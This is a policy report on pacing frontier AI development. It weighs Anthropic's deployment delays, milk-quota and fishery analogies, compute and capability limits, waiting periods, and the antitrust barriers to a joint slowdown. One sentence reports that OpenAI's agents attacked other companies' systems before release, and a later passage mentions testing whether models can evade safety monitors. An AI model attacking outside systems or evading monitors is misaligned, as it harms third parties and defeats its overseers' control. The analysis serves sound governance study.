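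Two or three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The effect is small largely because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods and use spare chips for experiments, so the postponed run may start from a better position. The delay may also hurt Anthropic less than it seems to, because continued research keeps the company from falling a full six weeks behind. The benefit of the delay also depends on how much safety and security work Anthropic completes before training begins.

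The 14-day wait could matter more because it repeats with every model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Suppose better AI doubles a company's research speed every *D* days, and the company waits before using each new version, so it always works with AI that is 14 days old. Its research then runs at 2^(−14/*D*) of the speed it could have reached. If *D* is 120 days, research is about 8% slower, and if *D* is 30 days, about 28% slower. The wait therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest. That is also when the company would fall furthest behind rivals that do not wait, and when it would be most tempted to end the experiment.

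Anthropic's pause in releases protects the public from people who might misuse a new model, but the company can still use the model internally. That leaves an important danger, because OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems before any release. The pause also came only three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, when the company had new products to sell. By early December the measures were a few days old, too recent to show whether customers would leave.

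### The race to the top

Competition for recruits is one part of the "Race to the Top," the idea that AI companies can compete on safety. In his November essay, Amodei also expects rivals to adopt published safety techniques and copy practices that win customers or good press. He thinks detailed public accounts of risk help society oversee the whole industry. He does not mean that careful companies should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

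Anthropic's scaling policy is the best evidence that one developer's safety measures can influence others. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies installed filters like its own to block requests for help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union then began to require them by law. Governments had also pressed companies to write frameworks at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause, though some of the later laws drew on the same ideas.

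However, the practices that spread were fairly cheap. Under this kind of competition, a company adopts a practice if it gains more in hiring, sales or reputation than the practice costs. Publishing a framework costs little until a model triggers a delay under it. A filter uses some computing power and annoys some customers. A pause costs more every week, while the admiration it wins probably does not keep growing. Anthropic's commitment to match a rival's better safeguards applies only if the company can do so at similar or lower cost, and does not include a promise to delay.

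Companies can copy a weaker safety commitment as easily as a stronger one. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's 2026 policy to justify weakening their own commitments, without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. Anthropic acknowledges that its thresholds did not create the agreement about risk it had hoped for, and that governments acted slowly.

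The strategy's other drawback is that a leading company speeds up the whole field. *What could be more topical on the EAF* presents a critic's argument that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. Amodei replies that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Nobody can observe how fast or how safely AI would have developed without the company, so its record can't show whether the gain in safety outweighed the added speed.

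A stronger test would be whether rivals copy a practice that requires a sacrifice. On the day Anthropic announced its delays, Altman and Brockman proposed limits for everyone, but proposing a shared limit requires less sacrifice than matching a delay.

### Is competition a reason or an excuse?

One explanation for this record is that competition keeps developers from stopping for long. Anthropic's loss of customers in September supports this explanation. Anthropic lost them even though it had released a new model two days before Astra appeared, so a company with nothing new to offer would presumably have lost more. A week after Amodei's essay, Anthropic was under enough pressure to consider speeding up a release. But Anthropic wasn't slowing down when it lost those customers, so the loss shows that rivals can take business, but not how much more a developer would lose by pausing.

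The evidence suggests that developers expect slowing down to hurt them more than it has so far. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it cited a situation that it said had not occurred. It also had enough cash to survive a short delay comfortably. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and soon afterward released the model that put Anthropic under pressure. The developers' fear could still be correct, since losses that are small after six weeks could be ruinous after a year. But no leading developer has stopped for long enough to find out, and each has reason to treat its own forecast of disaster as fact.

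Critics suspect that competition is an excuse for not slowing down. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that a company that will slow down only if every other frontier developer verifiably does so never has to slow down, because one of them will always refuse. The writer does not claim to know that Anthropic intends this. The wording of the pledge can't show whether Anthropic is sincere, because a company that wanted a joint slowdown might make the same conditional promise as one that did not.

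A company that sincerely promises to slow down under some condition should work harder to bring that condition about than one that only wants cover for going fast. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by March. Its later conduct was mixed. In October, safety advocates objected to a leaked draft bill from Anthropic because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company agreed to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In November, Amodei called for a legal speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and for government power to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. A company that only wanted cover would have little reason to ask for either, unless it expected Congress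 to refuse.

The November delays are also evidence against the harshest version of the charge, since Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to act. They are weaker evidence than their length suggests, because research continued and the company had just released a new model. Developers still move at this pace partly by choice, since the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI want progress to continue.

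A clear lead would be a harder test of Anthropic's sincerity. If it built a highly capable model and could see that no competitor was close, its policy would require it to hold back until it could make a strong case for safety or had used up its lead. With such a lead, Anthropic could not easily use competition as an excuse to hurry, but it would decide for itself whether the lead was clear enough for the requirement to apply.

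## Can enforced limits on production or speed stop a treadmill?

Enforced limits have stopped treadmills in milk production and fishing, but limits on farmland mostly failed. American farmers who had to plant fewer acres grew more on each acre. A Canadian dairy farmer, however, cannot sell more milk than the quota allows, no matter how productive the cows become. A limit on AI developers' compute could fail the way the farmland limits did, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

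### Fewer acres, bigger harvests

Supply control is an enforced limit on how much producers may make or on the inputs they may use. The US government adopted it in 1933, when the Agricultural Adjustment Act began paying farmers to plant less. Because that year's cotton was already planted, growers plowed up about 10 million acres, roughly a quarter of the crop. They still harvested about as much cotton as the year before. The weather was good, and growers had an incentive to plow up their poorest land. In 1934 Congress added a tax on any cotton a grower sold above a quota.

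Slippage is growth that continues under a limit because producers expand whatever the limit does not cover. Suppose a 100-acre farm produces 1,000 bushels, and its worst 20 acres yield only 6 bushels each. If the farmer has to idle a fifth of the land, he idles those 20 acres, and the harvest falls by 120 bushels to 880. Extra fertilizer then raises yields on the remaining land by 10%, to 968 bushels in total. The farm has idled 20% of its land but lost only about 3% of its harvest. Another 4% rise in yields would make up that loss.

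An acreage limit can speed up the treadmill. A farmer who may not plant more land can sell more only by raising yields. Yields of flue-cured tobacco, the main type in American cigarettes, more than doubled between the late 1930s and the mid-1960s, while the government limited acreage. In 1965 the program began to limit pounds as well as acres. After that, higher yields saved growers land and labor but no longer let them sell more.

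### The wheat vote of 1963

Cochrane wanted the government to limit the quantity each farmer could sell, using certificates that farmers could trade. As Kennedy's chief agricultural economist, he got a chance to try mandatory control, though the wheat program that growers voted on still relied partly on acreage limits. It needed two thirds of the votes in a May 1963 referendum. If it passed, every grower would have to plant less, and the government would support the price of most of the crop at about $2 a bushel. If it failed, growers could plant what they liked, and officials warned that the price might fall to about $1.

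Only about 48% voted yes. This is surprising if wheat growers were in a prisoner's dilemma. A binding vote is the usual way out of one, because growers can vote yes without the risk of being the only ones to hold back.

But many growers did not believe wheat would fall to $1 a bushel. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farm organization, campaigned against government control of farming and correctly predicted that Congress would pass something better if the vote failed. In 1964 Congress created a voluntary program that paid growers who chose to plant less. Growers had therefore been comparing mandatory control with whatever Congress would offer next, which looked better to them. Growers' interests also differed. A large farm with low costs could hope to expand, while small growers whom earlier quotas had exempted would have had to obey the new one.

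AI companies will not vote on their own regulation, but they can lobby, and they face a similar calculation. A developer can sincerely support a speed limit in general but oppose each bill because it expects a milder one later.

Payments to farmers who volunteered kept some land idle, but taxpayers had to fund them every year. In the 1970s the government reversed that policy. According to IATP, agriculture secretary Earl Butz told farmers to "plant fencerow to fencerow." Levins, Cochrane's biographer, concluded that Cochrane never found a "clean economic plan" for stopping the treadmill.

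### What Canada's milk quotas changed

Canada has limited milk production since the early 1970s. Each dairy farmer owns a quota, the right to sell a certain amount of butterfat a day. Officials set the total to match expected demand and base the price partly on farmers' costs. Tariffs of more than 200% keep out most dairy imports beyond a fixed amount.

In the earlier grain example, a new method cuts the cost of a unit from $4 to $3.40. Suppose each farm now has a quota of 1,000 units, and the method still costs $3.40 per unit at that output.

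| Once nearly all farms have adopted | Price | Adopter earns | Holdout earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | $4.20 | $832 | $200 |
| Quota of 1,000 units | $5.00 | $1,600 | $1,000 |

Adopting is worth about as much under the quota ($600 a year) as without it ($632), so farmers still adopt. But farmers who don't adopt earn what they did before anyone adopted. Adoption by others no longer hurts them, so the second condition for a treadmill no longer holds. Buyers pay more than the $4.20 a unit they would have paid without the quota.

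Some farmers still leave the business under the quota. A holdout makes $1 on each unit, while an adopter with room to expand could make $1.60, so the adopter can buy the holdout's quota at a price that leaves both better off. Canada had more than 100,000 dairy farms in the early 1970s and now has fewer than 10,000. Technology and consolidation continued much as they did in the United States, but a Canadian farmer who leaves has a valuable quota to sell.

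Newcomers have to buy quota. In the example, the right to sell one unit is worth up to $1.60 a year. If investors expect an 8% return, that right costs up to $20, and a new farm needs $20,000 of quota. An 8% return on $20,000 is $1,600 a year, which is the farm's entire profit. In Ontario and Quebec, the quota for a kilogram of butterfat a day, slightly less than a good cow produces, costs C$24,000 under a price cap. A farm that needed 100 kilograms would pay C$2.4 million for quota alone. Farmers who received their quota free gained a valuable asset, which gives them a strong reason to defend the system and helps explain why it has lasted.

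### Why halibut boats stopped hurrying

Regulators limited the total catch of Alaskan halibut for decades, which protected the fish but made boat owners compete harder. Any boat could fish until the fleet reached the limit, so owners bought faster and larger vessels. As the fleet caught fish faster, regulators had to shorten the season to keep the catch within the limit. By the early 1990s, most of the fishery opened for only two or three periods of about 24 hours a year. Crews fished through the night whatever the weather, and buyers had to freeze most of a year's catch at once.

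A small model shows how much such a race can waste. Suppose *n* boats compete for a catch worth *V* after ordinary costs, and each boat's share of the catch equals its share of all the money spent on speed. In equilibrium each boat spends

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Ten boats competing for $1 million of fish would each spend $90,000 on speed to catch $100,000 of fish. If all of them cut that spending by 90%, each would catch just as much and keep $91,000 instead of $10,000. But if only one boat made the cut, it would catch about $11,000 of fish and keep $2,000.

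In 1995 regulators gave each eligible boat owner a percentage of the total catch, based on past landings. Owners could fish their share at any time in the season and could sell it, within limits meant to keep a few owners from buying up the fishery. The season immediately lengthened to about eight months. A faster boat no longer caught more fish over the year, so owners could wait for safe weather and sell fresh halibut when prices were good. The number of boats fell, some crew members lost work, and people who wanted to start fishing had to buy a share from an existing holder.

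The limit on the total catch protected the fish, but it took individual shares to remove the reason to hurry. A single national allowance for AI training, open to whichever company used it first, could set off a similar rush to start training.

Individual compute allowances would avoid that rush but would not give AI developers the security that owners of halibut shares gained. Each share guaranteed its owner a quantity of fish, which a rival with a better boat could not take. A compute allowance guarantees only an input, so two developers with equal allowances would still compete for customers, and the one that used its chips better would win them.

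### What Amodei wants in law

Amodei's November essay moved from calls for a slowdown to an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026) summarized its five parts in *AI*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks.

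The other two parts would control speed directly. One, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Under the other, the law would set capability thresholds and block companies from training or deploying models beyond them without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a defense against lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

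Unlike voluntary restraint, a law of this kind could keep companies from losing ground by waiting, because their competitors would have to wait too. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days on its own. But such a law would work only if regulators could tell whether companies were obeying it and companies could not keep up their pace in ways it did not cover.

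### Freezing compute leaves most of the growth

Compute is the easiest thing to limit, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. But limiting compute is like limiting farmland in the acreage programs. Developers could still improve algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute, just as farmers could still raise their yield per acre.

Suppose that compute grows 3-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 18-fold. If regulators froze compute, it would still grow 6-fold. Each doubling of effective compute seems to add a roughly constant amount of capability, so the right comparison is between logarithms:

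ln 6 / (ln 3 + ln 6) = 1.79 / 2.89 ≈ 0.62.

Under the freeze, effective compute would still grow at about 62% of its original rate, so a 1,000-fold increase would take 3.9 years instead of 2.4.

The 6-fold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale of capability. Compute and algorithms usually improve together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore looked first at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so differences in capability showed the effect of compute alone. They fitted the equation

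*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because *k* differed so much among the three families, which gave a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Using the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones raised the central estimate to 9-fold. The table shows how much of the growth rate a compute freeze would leave if compute would otherwise have tripled each year.

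| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth of effective compute without a freeze | With a freeze | Share of growth rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | None | 0% |
| 6-fold | 18-fold | 6-fold | 62% |
| 9-fold | 27-fold | 9-fold | 67% |
| 50-fold | 150-fold | 50-fold | 78% |

The same study allows a rough check of the 62% figure. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms contributed about 0.3 of that, so a freeze would leave 54% of the growth. This share is lower because the study's figures imply that compute had been growing about 4.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for the algorithms' contribution, so the true share could be from about a fifth to nine tenths.

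Evidence from 2026 suggests that algorithms matter at least this much. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Outsiders had assumed much more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed the difference to algorithmic progress, which had outpaced the growth of compute.

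California's AI safety law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models it covers. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, warned that relying on this number alone would miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. If efficiency improves 6-fold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Any fixed threshold would therefore have to be lowered regularly, and each cut would bring more developers under the law.

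One reply in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the disclosure covers most of Anthropic's models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. It added that compute limits could still work if the most dangerous capabilities require larger training runs.

### Efficiency research also needs chips

The 62% figure assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate during a freeze. That is doubtful, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments use compute. The 6-fold gains happened while developers' stock of chips was growing fast. If the stock stopped growing, researchers would have to choose among experiments they could otherwise have run together, and efficiency would probably improve more slowly.

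The effect of the freeze depends on what it covers. A cap on the size of each training run would free chips for experiments, so efficiency might improve faster, as crop yields did when farmers put more fertilizer on fewer acres. A cap on all compute would prevent this but would limit how many customers a developer could serve.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting only the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, including experiments. In their illustration, a developer that paces itself cuts this share from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. The developer can keep earning money from its chips, which would make the limit easier to accept if it has long-term contracts to pay.

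The slowdown from such a cut depends on how much research relies on compute. Suppose the rate of efficiency gains is proportional to research compute raised to a power *e*. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% leaves about 30% of the original research compute. The table combines that cut with a freeze on the compute used in final training runs, and shows growth as a share of the original 18-fold rate.

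| Dependence on compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of growth rate left |
|---|---|---|
| None (*e* = 0) | 6-fold | 62% |
| Moderate (*e* = 0.5) | 2.7-fold | 34% |
| Full (*e* = 1) | 1.7-fold | 19% |

Nobody knows the right value of *e*, but automation should make research depend more on compute, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need a data center to think. Dean and Larsen's limit on research compute includes the compute used to run AI agents on capabilities work, so it covers a larger share of the research as AI does more of it.

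Companies could try to evade this limit by calling capabilities research something else. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, each company would log and label all its workloads and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the summary, and the company would describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not stop a determined cheater, but they believe further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

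Capabilities research will be hard to define. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because they want companies to have compute left for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models.

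### Measuring the models themselves

Tobacco regulators dealt with slippage by limiting the crop's weight. The equivalent for AI is to limit what models can do, as Amodei's capability thresholds would. Such limits would cover gains from both chips and algorithms, but capability can't be measured as directly as weight.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's figures. He objected, however, that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

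OpenAI's models illustrate the objection. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It would also have pushed developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears could produce less safe models.

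Kaplan would instead combine an index of finished models' capabilities with tests of whether they can evade safety monitors and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. An index avoids the problem with loss, but it gives a result only after a company has trained the model, and it can lag behind events. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. That may be good enough to prompt an inspection, but a law that punished companies on such evidence would punish many that had done nothing wrong.

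Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most useful for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. Regulators' test results would therefore become less reliable as the need for accurate ones grew.

AI's share of research is closer to what a limit on recursive self-improvement is meant to control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking it, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their compute. But this share is hard to define, because an AI that runs a thousand experiments a person thought of has done nearly all the labor and perhaps little of the thinking. METR had unusually good access when it assessed Anthropic, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations,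 and researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to combine it.

### How much would a waiting period slow AI?

A waiting period avoids some of these problems because a regulator can count days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of a new model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing until the wait ends. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

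A developer might try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements internally, none large enough to count as a new model. The proposal deals with this by comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so small gains add up until they trigger the rule. Somebody must still judge when a model is "substantially more capable," so part of the measurement problem remains.

The waiting period would not stop research, because staff could continue working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated its effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. Amodei had hoped to gain one or two extra years, and 126 days is about a third of one year.

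Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add up to 84 days, and waiting 60 days would add up to almost a year. These totals overstate the delay unless research stops completely during each wait.

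Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 60-day wait would slow research only a little when AI was improving slowly and most when it was improving fastest, as long as companies kept obeying the rule. A compute freeze would not have this effect. If better AI could double the speed of research every 120 days, the 60-day wait would hold research to about 71% of the speed it could otherwise have reached, and to 25% if the doubling took only 30 days.

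annawang prefers such a wait to a delay in training, because developers could use all the algorithmic gains made during the delay as soon as training resumed. A farmer who saves fertilizer during a year of idle land can do something similar the next spring.

### Who would the limits cover?

Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A small developer would not have to buy a quota from OpenAI before training its first model, whereas new Canadian dairy farmers must buy quotas from existing ones. Tradable compute allowances would be more like milk quotas. If the government allocated them according to past use, today's leading companies would receive a valuable asset and have a reason to keep the total small.

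Exempting companies behind the frontier also allows slippage. Open-weight developers were about four months behind in 2026, so if the leaders stopped at a capability threshold, the followers could reach it within months. The law would have to cover them once they reached it, or they would pass the companies it was holding back. Canada protects its milk quotas with tariffs, because foreign farmers could otherwise supply whatever Canadian farmers did not. A national limit on AI would face the same pressure from developers abroad, and downloaded open-weight models do not go through customs.

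## Can competitors agree to slow down, and is that legal?

AI companies that agreed to slow down would risk breaking American antitrust law. They would also have trouble holding one another to the deal, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts. A law requiring them to slow down would avoid both problems, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Competitors sometimes want such a law even though none of them would follow it alone.

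### Hockey helmets

In 1969 an opponent hit Boston Bruins hockey player Ted Green with a stick and fractured his skull. Most professionals still played without helmets. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1973 paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with one player's explanation that he thought it foolish to go without a helmet but did so because the other players did. He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Some players also believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage.

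Schelling studied choices between two options in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. He asked how many people must hold back together to do better than if nobody did. Suppose five AI developers can each race or hold back. If *m* hold back, each of them earns *m*, and each racer earns *m* + 2.

| Developers holding back | Each of them earns | Each racer earns |
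|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

If five developers all race, each earns 2. If three of them hold back together, those three earn 3 each, even though the other two keep racing and earn more. So an agreement can be worthwhile without including everyone. But any of the three could earn 4 by leaving, and the two left behind would then earn at most 2.

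The example assumes that each developer's restraint helps all the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger everyone faces depends on the most capable company, so an agreement that left out a leading developer would achieve little.

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979 but exempted players who had already signed contracts, and the last player without a helmet retired in 1997. Most players already wore helmets by 1979, largely because of injuries and changing fashion. A league can also enforce a helmet rule easily, because it decides who may play and referees can see who is wearing one. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would be harder to enforce, because outsiders cannot see whether a company is training a better model.

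### Cigarette companies leave television

Much cigarette advertising won customers from rival brands, so a company that stopped alone would lose sales, but the companies would all save money if they stopped together. In 1969, when federal regulators were threatening to ban cigarette commercials, the companies offered to all stop advertising on radio and television, and asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law if they did. Congress instead banned the commercials, starting January 2, 1971.

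The industry's spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $360 million in 1970 to about $250 million in 1971, according to the Federal Trade Commission. By 1975 it had reached about $490 million, roughly the 1970 level after inflation. The companies had moved their money to magazines, billboards and promotions, much as farmers under acreage limits moved theirs to fertilizer. *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2013) describes the same sharp fall and recovery.

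The ban on cigarette TV advertising seems to have raised tobacco companies' profits anyway. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988), in *Finessing the Political System*, found that it increased the value of the companies' shares. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found signs that competition weakened and profits rose.

Some of that gain may have come from a change that harmed the public. From 1967, broadcasters that ran cigarette commercials also had to carry anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages disappeared along with the commercials. *The Demand for Cigarettes* (Hamilton, 1972) estimated that the messages had reduced smoking by more than the commercials had increased it.

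### Why private promises break down

The cigarette companies had already tried to restrain their advertising without a law. In 1964 they adopted a code that barred advertising aimed at people under 21 and let an outside administrator fine violators up to $100,000. But a company could escape the fines by leaving the code. Lorillard left in 1966, and American Tobacco soon followed.

In the two-firm example at the start of this report, a firm that breaks a joint promise to hold back raises its profit from 3 to 5. A fine of more than 2 would make breaking the promise unprofitable if the firm were certain to be caught. With a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed 4. An agreement therefore needs inspectors as well as penalties, and the penalties must still apply to a company that leaves the agreement. Rivals who can watch each other may be able to keep holding back by threatening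 to race again, but only if the danger is high enough.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels, groups of competitors that agree to limit competition. The average cartel lasted about five years. Cheating destroyed some, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems. A pact among the leading AI developers would face new competitors quickly, since open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading models in 2026.

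### Two antitrust cases

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement hurt them can collect three times their losses. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges over the most blatant agreements, such as price fixing.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on the equipment and, according to the department, had also agreed that none would install new equipment before the others. In California, they had said they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers in 1964, they fitted controls to their 1966 models.

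The carmakers settled later in 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. They promised not to restrain competition over pollution controls, without admitting that they had done so. Because no court ruled on the accusations, the case set no precedent for AI companies.

The carmakers' alleged agreement would have ended their competition to improve safety equipment, saving each company the cost of keeping up while Californians continued to breathe smog. An AI slowdown would instead hold back the dangerous product and leave companies free to improve its safeguards. But a joint safety standard could have the same effect as the carmakers' alleged deal if the companies also agreed not to exceed it.

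*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a more serious obstacle. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that antitrust policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad." A group that considered competition harmful in its industry would have to take that argument to Congress.

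AI companies that justified a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would have a better chance of defending cooperation that leaves them free to compete, such as sharing reports of accidents or agreeing on how to test models. Courts usually judge such agreements by their effects on competition. A sports league can require helmets because teams need common rules to play one another, but AI companies can sell their products without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

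### The lawsuit of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, in a federal court in California. The subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

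The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals. They also cite the July statement on pacing. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition.

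Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a deal. None of the executives named a speed or a date, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released better models within weeks. Subscribers would also find it hard to prove they had lost money while models were improving and getting cheaper.

A more specific public promise could be riskier. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes a pledge that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. If a rival answered with a matching pledge, the two might look like an offer and an acceptance. The Federal Trade Commission has treated a public offer as a violation even when nobody accepted it. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war. A company's lawyers would notice the resemblance between that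 proposal and a conditional pledge to slow down, although a promise about safety differs from one about prices.

### Who could permit a slowdown?

In his September essay, Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between companies or at least make them possible. According to Huamani, he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start working to give the public confidence.

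Both can be right, because companies can do a lot of safety work together without limiting competition. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for this work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Under one federal law, for example, companies that register a joint research venture with the government face ordinary rather than triple damages in an antitrust suit. But Altman's answer doesn't settle whether rivals could agree to delay their next models.

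A promise from officials would offer limited protection. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to keep its price up said federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. The Supreme Court held that such approval did not excuse the companies, because Congress had not authorized the arrangement. The Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but customers can still sue.

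Congress could pass an exemption, and some senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the conversations Amodei mentioned.

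In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed government guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that limit competition. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* case might bar agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. A third preferred direct regulation of AI because developers' own incentives had not kept the public safe.

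One expert who favored guidance pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already revising their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines could specify which safety talks are acceptable, but they could not legalize a joint slowdown that a court found to violate the Sherman Act.

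### What the White House Accord requires

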